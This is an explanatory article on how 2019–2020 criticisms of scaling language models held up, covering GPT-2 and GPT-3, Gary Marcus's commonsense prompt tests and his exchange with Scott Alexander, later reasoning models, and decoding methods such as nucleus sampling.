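# The case against scaling language models in 2019 and 2020, and how it held up

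## What was claimed for larger language models in 2019 and 2020

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. In February 2019 the San Francisco company OpenAI announced one called GPT-2. By May 2020 its successor, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger but used almost the same method. This is an example of scaling, which means improving a model by adding adjustable numbers, training text and computation while keeping the method much the same. Researchers disagreed sharply about what scaling could achieve. Some expected steady gains and, eventually, machines that understand language. Others argued that the gains would run out, or that larger models would only get better at producing text that looks right. Many of the doubters supported their arguments with experiments or calculations that can now be checked.

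### Predicting the next word

For any stretch of text, GPT-2 computes how probable each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, is as the next one. It then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the approach, gave an example in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. His example began with the words "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", after which the name of a language is likely and most other tokens are close to impossible. GPT-2 continued with "Greek", and then with a sentence about having written Greek since elementary school.

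Training uses the same calculation on text that people have already written. Suppose the real text continues with "Greek" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.5. Its loss, the penalty for that prediction, is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Had it given "Greek" 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. An automatic procedure then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the loss falls, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the answers. For a whole passage the probabilities multiply:

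p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Researchers often convert the average loss into a figure called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

It is not obvious why a word predictor should be good for anything except finishing sentences. But many tasks can take the form of a text to finish. If the text so far is a question, a likely continuation is its answer. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, asked the model who wrote the book on the origin of species. It answered "Charles Darwin" and gave that answer a probability of 83.4%. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, it answered "California", with 59.2%. (It is Alaska.)

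All the training described so far is pretraining, the first and largest stage, on text prediction alone. The usual next step in 2019 was fine-tuning: developers took a pretrained model and trained it further on labelled examples of a single task, which changed its parameters again. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, put the typical number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands. Zero-shot and few-shot tests leave the parameters alone. In a zero-shot test the prompt contains an instruction, say to translate a sentence into French, and no examples. In a few-shot test the prompt also contains some finished translations, typically 10 to 100 examples in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model has to continue the pattern. (The labels took a while to settle. Radford's team described its GPT-2 tests as zero-shot even where the prompt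 included sample translations.)

In early 2019, results on a test called CoQA could be used to show either how good language models were or how little they did without task-specific training. CoQA consists of conversational questions about short documents, with responses scored by their overlap with human answers. A fine-tuned system built on BERT, a much smaller model than GPT-2, was approaching the human score of 89, while GPT-2 scored 55 without using any of the 127,000 training examples. GPT-3 later scored 81.5 zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot.

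### From BERT to GPT-3

These are the main models that the critics were judging:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (largest version) | Google | 2018 | about 0.3 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | early 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

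All six use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. BERT differs from the others because it fills gaps using the words on both sides. This makes it poorly suited to writing running text, and researchers mostly used it with fine-tuning. Complaints about BERT's test scores and GPT-2's rambling stories therefore concern rather different systems, even though both became arguments against "language models".

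The training text also grew, by a factor of about 14 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, while the number of parameters grew by a factor of about 117. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. It trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), a summary of a workshop held in October 2020.

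The dates matter for judging the critics, because those writing before May 2020 had published results only from models of up to 17 billion parameters in this line. GPT-3, announced that month, was ten times larger. In the first half of 2019, most outsiders could not test the full GPT-2. OpenAI feared misuse and released the models in stages, starting with a version with 117 million parameters in February and following with one with 345 million in May.

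### Prediction, abilities, understanding

"Scaling working" could mean at least three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence, but people on both sides often talked about them as one.

The most modest claim was that prediction would keep improving as models grew. Radford's team had good support for this over the range they tried. They trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on text collections not used in training. On one standard collection, the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 65.9 to 47.3 to 40.3 to 35.8 as size went up. The largest model still underfitted its training text, meaning that it had not captured all the patterns there, and longer training was still helping. In January 2020 other researchers at OpenAI fitted smooth curves, the "scaling laws", to this kind of improvement. Results from four models cannot show where the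 improvement would stop, but anyone with enough computers can measure whether it continues.

A bolder claim is that better prediction will lead to useful abilities. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, hypothesised that more computation and data should improve question answering, summarising and translation, because these are all part of predicting text in general. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, and French sentences followed by their English translations, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also have to predict those answers and translations as well as possible. Radford and colleagues recognised that this argument only covers a model that has reached the best possible score, and that it is an open question whether real training gets anywhere near that.

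GPT-2's results gave both sides reasonable evidence in 2019, because its scores improved with size but were mostly poor. Across the tasks, scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling in size brought a roughly similar gain. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions in a large set of real search queries, compared with at most 1.0% for the smallest model and 30 to 50% for systems that could look up documents. Its summaries of news stories scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. The paper called this performance "far from use-able".

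Brown and colleagues then tested the claim about abilities directly by training GPT-3, a far larger model. They reasoned that if prediction improves smoothly with size, the ability to pick up a task from its prompt might too. Averaged over 42 tests, performance rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. Better prediction therefore brought better abilities on the whole, but it did not guarantee any particular ability. GPT-3 still struggled on some reading tests and on tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another.

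The strongest claim was that scaling would lead to understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a lecture in March 2019 that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to "perfectly predict the next word, that would be the ...". Seabrook (2019), in *The Next Word*, an article for The New Yorker, quoted the line and asked him about it. Sutskever backed off a little, saying that he had used "understanding" informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand. He meant that a system that predicts the next word well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely.

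In The Gradient, Marcus quoted the original sentence without the qualification, as something Sutskever had told the magazine, and called it "fundamentally misguided". He argued that prediction is one part of comprehension, and that the larger part is interpretation, which means working out what has happened, to whom and where. People understand sentences they could never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience probably did not expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood him. Marcus also had a set of test questions on which GPT-2 did badly.

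The Shakespeare point seems weaker than it first looks. A perfect predictor, in the statistical sense, gives every word the right probability, which is low for surprising words, so it does not have to guess every word. To do that at the end of a sum or a detective story, a system would need some way of keeping track of the sum or the story, which is a good part of what Marcus means by interpretation. But Sutskever's sentence also has a weakness. No real model predicts perfectly, so no failure by a real model can refute it. The version he gave Seabrook, with "well enough", is more useful, but only once someone specifies how well is enough and what behaviour would count as understanding.

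Whether language models could understand language was still unsettled at the end of 2020. Tamkin and colleagues report that one participant at the October workshop said the improvement with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Participants agreed less about understanding. Some thought it required intentions, or the ability to act on requests in the real world, and some thought it required a grasp of cause and effect. Others doubted that the question mattered if the model did the task. Someone could accept that prediction would keep improving, hope for some new abilities, and still completely reject the claim that the models understood language.

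### How common the doubts were

The best numbers come from May and June 2022, when *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people working in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies these systems. One item tested a very strong claim for scaling, that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given all the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, but on average respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the largest such gap in the survey.

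However, someone could expect larger models to improve for decades and still answer no to that item, because of the word "any". On other items, 72% thought that the field focused too much on scale, but 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense. So at least a third of those who took a side thought that text-only models could understand language but did not think that scaling would solve everything.

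These figures cannot give the exact level of doubt in 2020, but they make it hard to dismiss the earlier critics as a fringe. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified by having published at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. Academics made up 73% of respondents. Americans made up 58%, compared with 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association. This imbalance probably matters, because 61% of American respondents thought that text-only models could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. The survey was also taken in 2022, when respondents had had two years to get used to GPT-3.

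### How to judge an old objection

For each objection, we ask exactly what the critic claimed, what anyone could have known at the time, what happened later, and what caused the change.

The exact claim matters because "GPT-2 does not understand what it writes" and "larger models will stop improving" are different statements, and a better model refutes only the second. Whether an objection was reasonable depends on what people could have known at the time, and has to be judged separately from whether it proved correct, since even a badly argued forecast can turn out right. Someone who looked at GPT-2's 4.1% in 2019 and doubted that a larger copy would be much use had evidence for that view, regardless of how GPT-3 later performed.

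It is easy to mistake why a later model succeeds where GPT-2 failed. GPT-3 used much the same method as GPT-2, with more parameters, more text from more varied sources, and longer training, so scaling is the natural explanation when it passes a test that GPT-2 failed under similar conditions. The cause is harder to identify for later chatbots because their developers also changed how they answer through further training after pretraining, called post-training, for instance by teaching them to follow instructions or by rewarding good responses. Some can also search the web or run programs. If such a system gets right what GPT-2 got wrong, the critic's example no longer holds, but showing that size was the reason requires a comparison with the pretrained model alone.

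## Gary Marcus's question tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus based his case against GPT-2 mainly on short prompts that anyone could try. He typed the beginning of a simple sentence or story, let the model continue it, and judged whether the continuation made sense. Seven months later he did the same with GPT-3. Other people have since tried many of his prompts on newer models, so answers to the same questions can be compared over several years.

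### The essay on GPT-2

Marcus opened his January 2020 essay in The Gradient with an old dispute about the mind. Nativists, including Marcus himself, think that intelligence needs some built-in structure, such as an innate grammar or a basic sense of objects, space and time. Empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, think that intelligence can come almost entirely from learning through experience. Marcus treated GPT-2 as an unusually good test of Locke's view because it had no built-in grammar or idea of an object but had an enormous amount of text to learn from.

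Marcus credited the model with writing sentences that were almost always grammatical, mostly keeping to the topic and characters it started with, and coping well with typos. It could also answer some everyday factual questions. He was impressed that one algorithm and a large collection of text had produced all this without anyone writing rules about boats or animals.

GPT-2's failures were in keeping track of the situations Marcus described. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. Given the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, its conclusion was that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise. Another prompt stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. In one run, GPT-2 continued that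 Peter hadn't known until that night that Susan was a ghost, rather than giving the correct conclusion that Peter loves Susan.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had attributed the counting errors to a quirk of numbers, on which the network had no specific training. (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, discussed later, also found GPT-2 bad at small sums.) Marcus replied with prompts that contained no numbers. GPT-2 correctly answered that someone from Athens probably speaks Greek, so he tried five other places that he expected to be rarer in its training text. Only Figueres in Spain produced the expected language. GPT-2 answered that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole and someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English. Its answers also changed from run to run. It gave the most likely language of a man from Delphi as Greek in one run, Latin in another and "Coptic Arabic" in a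 third.

The essay's only overall score is 20.6%, GPT-2's accuracy on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced the month before at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He did not report the number of questions, the scoring method, or any scores for people or other models, so the result is hard to interpret.

Marcus concluded that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had so far failed, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-2 clearly could not follow a simple story reliably, but these prompts were not enough to show that a different approach was needed. A researcher who believes that text predictors will never reason reliably would expect GPT-2 to get the cookie question wrong. So would one who believes that they will, but only at a thousand times GPT-2's size. GPT-2's failure therefore gives neither of them much reason to change their mind.

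Telling the two views apart would require running the same prompts on models of several sizes and checking whether errors became rarer. OpenAI had released all four sizes of GPT-2 by then, so Marcus could have tried this, at least over a small range. Radford and colleagues had compared model sizes on their own tests, and the scores mostly rose with size.

Marcus compared GPT-2 with small networks that Jeffrey Elman, a neural network pioneer, had trained in the 1990s on a collection of text about 8 million times smaller. He thought the problems had stayed more or less the same since then. But Elman's networks handled sentences like "cat move" and could not have attempted the trophy question, so there is no earlier reasoning score to show a trend.

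The essay's advice about research money seems reasonable for January 2020. Marcus only asked people to consider alternatives, and disappointing results from one very large project were a sensible reason to do so. But the essay offered little evidence for its forecast about larger models.

### The tests of GPT-3

GPT-3 gave Marcus a second, much larger model to test, although OpenAI did not give him access. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran the prompts for Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies common-sense reasoning. Marcus and Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, presented six failures:

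- Someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a little grape juice into their cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
- A dining table is wider than a doorway. GPT-3 proposed removing the door, and cut it in half with a table saw.
- A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit.
- Someone has left their clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."
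- Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he has one. GPT-3 had Penny add that he would get a top.
- Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 ended up describing the founding of a cremation association.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2. They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit. In fact, the training text had grown by a factor of about 14, while the number of parameters had grown about a hundredfold.

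The article linked to the complete results, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which lists 157 tests based on about 80 prompts. Nearly all the prompts were run at two settings. At "temperature 0" the model always takes the most probable next token, and at the other setting it picks partly at random among likely tokens. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

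They also explained that they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that got a reasonable answer and kept no record of how many they dropped. Partly for this reason, they called their totals "essentially meaningless".

That was honest and unusually thorough for a magazine article, but it also means that nobody can work out how often GPT-3 failed at ordinary questions of this kind. There might have been one discarded success for every published failure, or a hundred. The article showed only the failures, though GPT-3 had answered two of the six questions correctly at the other setting. Its other answer to the table question was to take the table apart, and its other answer to the lemonade question was that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass.

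Some critics also objected to the grading. In one prompt, a restaurant has forgotten to bring a spoon and the customer tries to drink the soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already absurd, and a story that starts absurdly is likely to continue that way. Marcus and Davis could also be generous, as when they counted as a success a continuation that called a twelve-inch box too small for an eight-inch plate and then recommended packing material to fill the empty space.

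The full list contains better evidence for Marcus and Davis's view than their article does. They ran the juice story with grape juice, bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital after each of the last three, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers as successes. The grape juice was fatal. The story ended badly with every liquid, which suggests that GPT-3 was continuing a familiar build-up, with its careless mistake and blocked nose, and that the liquid made little difference. If so, the three successes are no more evidence of understanding than the failure is. These are only a few runs, but changing one detail and keeping the rest fixed is a much better test than collecting strange answers.

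Another result is harder to reconcile with Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". In a long story about a walk to an island, a hotel keeper mentions that the town with the huge Masonic lodge is Gloucester, and that anyone who reaches it has gone too far. Later the walker sees a large building with a Masonic sign. In GPT-3's continuation, the walker is in Gloucester and has gone too far. Marcus and Davis called this one of its more impressive successes. To produce it, GPT-3 had to connect the sign with the hotel keeper's much earlier remark and apply that remark to the walk.

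### When the prompt is at fault

A pretrained language model continues text, and a wrong answer is sometimes a good continuation. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, found examples of this in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020), a month before Marcus and Davis published. He began each session with OpenAI's suggested prompt, which consisted of five sensible questions and their correct answers. GPT-3 answered many everyday questions well, but it also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. It had trouble with sequences of actions too. When Lacker described putting a pencil in a box that held two shoes and then taking out one shoe, GPT-3 said that a shoe was left but didn't mention the pencil.

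Lacker pointed out that his prompt contained no nonsense questions and no sequences of actions. Every example paired a question with a confident answer, so GPT-3 kept giving confident answers.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, added an introduction to the prompt saying that the AI answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also included two examples, and GPT-3 began to reject nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* described a larger trial with more examples, in which GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. So the model could often tell the difference, which Lacker's results had not shown.

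The same trial showed that the ability was fragile. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how hard drives work as nonsense, apparently because both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. The tester added two sensible "how" questions to the prompt, tried again and counted the corrected answer. After another nonsense example, about where rocks learn to play the piano, GPT-3 rejected the sensible question of where people learn to play it.

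Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating familiar questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject odd but meaningful questions. He wrote a prompt that also allowed "I don't know" as an answer. GPT-3 rejected two meaningful questions with "yo be real": whether there were as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting was within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis thought it did better than chance but was certainly not reliable, which seems right.

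These experiments imply that wrong answers are hard to interpret when a language model is tested with a few prompts. The model may lack the ability, or the prompts may not have brought it out. A right answer under a fair prompt does show that the model can produce that answer.

Marcus and Davis had anticipated this defence. They had found a longer prompt, with instructions about dangerous mixtures and two answers to choose from, that led GPT-3 to call the grape juice safe, though guessing would also be right half the time. But they argued that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. A user who must already know the answer to recognise a good prompt gets little help from the model.

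This is a good argument that GPT-3 was unreliable, even if rewording each failed prompt would have produced a correct answer. Marcus and Davis also claimed that GPT-3 lacked the relevant knowledge altogether, which the argument does not show.

It would also have helped to know how people respond to the same prompts. In one of Marcus's GPT-2 examples, the speaker grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and GPT-2 had to fill in the language they spoke fluently. It chose Spanish, and Marcus marked it wrong because he expected English. But Americans rarely say that they speak fluent English. When Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gave people the unfinished sentence, 33% of them completed it with something other than English.

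### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In mid-2022 Scott Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 most of the prompts that Marcus had published as failures, and reported the results in *My Bet* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He judged that it got five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the failures from the Technology Review article. Its answers now had four cookies, the legs removed from the table and the clothes at the dry cleaner's. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court, but the answer added that this would not normally be appropriate, so Alexander gave it half a mark. He also tried a similar question each time, to check that OpenAI hadn't just corrected Marcus's examples.

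Alexander saw a repeating cycle. Marcus would show that a model failed at something easy and argue that the task needed real intelligence. A year or two later a newer model would do it, and Marcus would find something slightly harder. Alexander said this did not prove Marcus wrong, since a chatbot could lose one silly habit after another and still have nothing like human intelligence. But he argued that if some essential ingredient was missing, Marcus had not identified it with any of his examples, because newer models kept succeeding at them.

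In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that newer models had fixed several of the examples, and that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given question right. But he argued that the general problems remained, and that he and Davis could still easily find new failures in physical, social and temporal reasoning. He thought that whether this kept happening mattered more than whether models got particular sentences right. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same.

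The bet would not have settled much, because two determined critics can find plenty of failures in a model that is wrong a third of the time, and probably also in one that is wrong 1% of the time. The two men disagreed about whether the error rate would keep falling. Measuring that requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers, then asking each new model all of them.

Davis and Marcus soon did something closer to this. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 of the 2020 prompts, including those that GPT-3 had originally got right:

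| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and went off topic less, but it was hardly more accurate under their strict grading. It also did worse on some prompts. When asked how many frogs would be on a log if there were six, two left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

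They noted that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could see improvement but not deterioration. This matters because the answers are partly random. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get about half right when retested on the questions it failed, even if it hadn't improved. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is better than half, but six questions is a very small sample.

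Their own figures have the same problem at an earlier step, since they had picked prompts that AI Dungeon failed, and GPT-3 then got 45% of the tests right. They also used two settings in 2020 and one in 2022, and with samples of this size a difference of five points could easily be chance. The two reruns are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the newer model was somewhat better at these prompts, much better at staying on the subject, and still wrong very often.

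Alexander then proposed several bets about the longer term, and Marcus took two of them in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*. Marcus put the probability that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander put it at 60%. Marcus put the probability that it would need symbol manipulation (explicit operations on symbols, as in ordinary computer programs) at 80%, while Alexander put it at 34%. Marcus also insisted that he had called the failures evidence for trying other methods, never proof. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read novels, watch films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

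GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. By then the prompts and discussion of them had been online for months or years, and commenters suspected that they were in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple of the examples and GPT-4 still did well, which is reassuring but limited evidence. Marcus rightly complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data, so nobody outside the company could tell what explained its success.

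### How much of the improvement came from size

Alexander's experiment did not test size, although he called his post "AI Size Solves Flubs". The 2022 model was from OpenAI's InstructGPT line and had more training than the original GPT-3, but Alexander gave no evidence that it had more parameters. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 is a better test, because both were pretrained models built in much the same way. But the best-known retest of Marcus's questions on GPT-3 also changed the wording. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 answered them well when the prompt presented them as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, "a very smart man" who answers correctly. Three other changes in how developers and users worked with these models make it even harder to attribute the later results to size.

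Chain-of-thought prompting, the simplest of them, gets the model to write out its working without changing the model itself. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it must give the number of frogs immediately, it has to do both steps of the sum within that computation. If it first writes that six minus two is four, "four" becomes part of the text, and the model then only has to add three. In 2022 researchers found that even adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt considerably raised GPT-3's scores on some standard reasoning tests.

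Model size still mattered. Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), who introduced the method with worked examples, found that it helped large models much more than small ones. Writing out the steps also doesn't give a right answer if the steps are wrong. Marcus reported that Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's dead cow would be alive again and told it to think step by step. Its steps included a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and its answer was that the dead cow would be alive again in nine months.

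Instruction tuning does change the model. Developers fine-tune it on good responses that people have written to a range of requests. People then rank several of the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. The model comes to treat a prompt as a request for help, whereas a purely pretrained model may treat it as the opening of a story. Many of Marcus's prompts required this change. Alexander found that the 2022 model failed to say where some keys left in a pub were when he used Marcus's original sentence, but answered correctly when he asked a direct question.

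People found the models much more useful after this training. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that human judges preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But better answers to typical requests don't necessarily reflect better reasoning, and the small gain in Davis and Marcus's rerun suggests that tuning improved relevance more than accuracy on difficult prompts.

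Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers went further, and OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made the method prominent. The model writes many attempts at a maths or programming problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of working that led to correct answers. Over many problems, it gets better at breaking a task into parts, checking its results and going back after a mistake.

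A commenter on the GPT-4 test in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* observed that people usually publish their solutions without the false starts. A pretrained model has therefore been trained on many finished arguments but little of the searching that produced them. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), Benjamin Todd argued that "reasoning models" do better because they can double-check their work, and that they are still language models.

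Models now do well on problems like Marcus's, and nobody had to replace the neural network with the kind of symbolic system he favoured. But these models also had training that GPT-2 and GPT-3 never had, and they use much more computation on each answer. Larger pretraining alone probably explains a good part of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3. For later gains, these tests cannot separate the effect of larger pretraining from the effects of the other changes.

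### Puzzles for reasoning models

The same argument resumed over reasoning models in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they also wrote out less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

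Critics soon found problems with the experiment. Alex Lawsen pointed out that a complete list of moves for the largest towers would not fit within the models' output limits. Models could write a short program to generate the moves when he asked for one. (Lacker had noticed something similar in 2020, when GPT-3 wrote correct code for reversing a list but made a mistake when it reversed one itself.) Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. These flaws undermine the most dramatic results, but they don't explain why the models also failed some small river-crossing puzzles with short solutions. It seems most likely that the models of early 2025 could reason through many problems but could not reliably carry out a long procedure, which is close to the weakness that Marcus and Davis had described in GPT-3.

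The questions had become much harder, though. In January 2020, GPT-2 could not finish "A is bigger than B". By mid-2025, people were arguing about whether models could list the moves for a thousand-move puzzle.

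## Loss of coherence in long generated texts

Marcus's prompts mostly asked GPT-2 to finish a sentence or a very short story, but longer texts exposed other weaknesses. In The Gradient, Marcus wrote that GPT-2 began to drift off topic over long passages and was much better at surrealist prose than at non-fiction. One of his samples begins with Dr Marcus admitting that GPT-2 writes well. In the next sentence, Dr Marcus wonders when the Chinese invaded Xinjiang, and by the end the US armed forces have retreated to Taiwan.

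GPT-2 also repeated and contradicted itself. OpenAI's announcement of the model featured a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 gave these unicorns four horns. OpenAI said it had needed ten tries to get that story.

In December 2019 The Economist printed an "interview" in which GPT-2 answered questions about the coming year, and described the answers as unedited. Marcus reported that for every answer printed, the magazine left out four that were less coherent or less funny. Mind Matters (2020), a news site often sceptical of AI, complained that "unedited" made the interview look like a straightforward chat. Each answer may have been unedited, but choosing the best of five made the model look more coherent than it was. If only one in four of GPT-2's answers made sense, choosing from five would still produce a sensible answer about 76% of the time (1 − (3/4)⁵).

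### Why the likeliest words make bad text

Some of GPT-2's worst writing came from its decoding method more than from what it had learned. A language model supplies only probabilities, and the decoding method uses them to choose each token. Anyone running the model can change this method without retraining. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared decoding methods on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, using each method to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens that continued the openings of real web pages.

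The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several continuations going at once, 16 for example, and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Both tend to get stuck in loops. When Holtzman's team gave GPT-2 the opening of the unicorn story, beam search produced half a sentence about researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the university's name over and over.

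The most probable text is not a typical text, even under a good model, which should give high probability to good text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence contains about 40 tails. Human writing contains a surprising word every so often. The model's perplexity was 12.38 on the human passages and 1.50 on the greedy ones, where almost every token was easy to predict. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so a text in which every word is as predictable as possible won't resemble human writing.

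Each time a phrase occurs, the model also gives a higher probability to the same phrase coming next. Holtzman's team found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it never picks a less likely one that would end the repetition.

The opposite approach, pure sampling, picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. This removes the loops but produces nonsense. In the unicorn story, the animals became "Bolivian Cavalleros" whose speech included "Lunch, marge". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together receive too much probability. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, the chance of picking at least one in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Each mistake then becomes part of the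 text the model is continuing, which makes further mistakes more likely.

### Nucleus sampling

Holtzman's team proposed a compromise called nucleus sampling. It keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, p. It then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to pick a token at random.

Here is an example with invented probabilities and p = 0.95, for the text "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent":

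| Next token | Probability | Running total | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| English | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Italian | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 50,253 others | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling keeps only three tokens after the Athens sentence. After "She opened the box and found a", hundreds of nouns would be reasonable, and it would keep most of them. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens. With k = 40, it would keep 37 more tokens than nucleus sampling after the Athens sentence and discard many good nouns after the box sentence.

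Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times:

| Source of text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 continuations) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

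Nucleus sampling also scored highest, at 0.97, on a measure that combined human ratings with the model's own probabilities. Top-k sampling with k = 640 scored 0.94, so a well-chosen k did nearly as well. The main improvement came from no longer searching for the most probable text.

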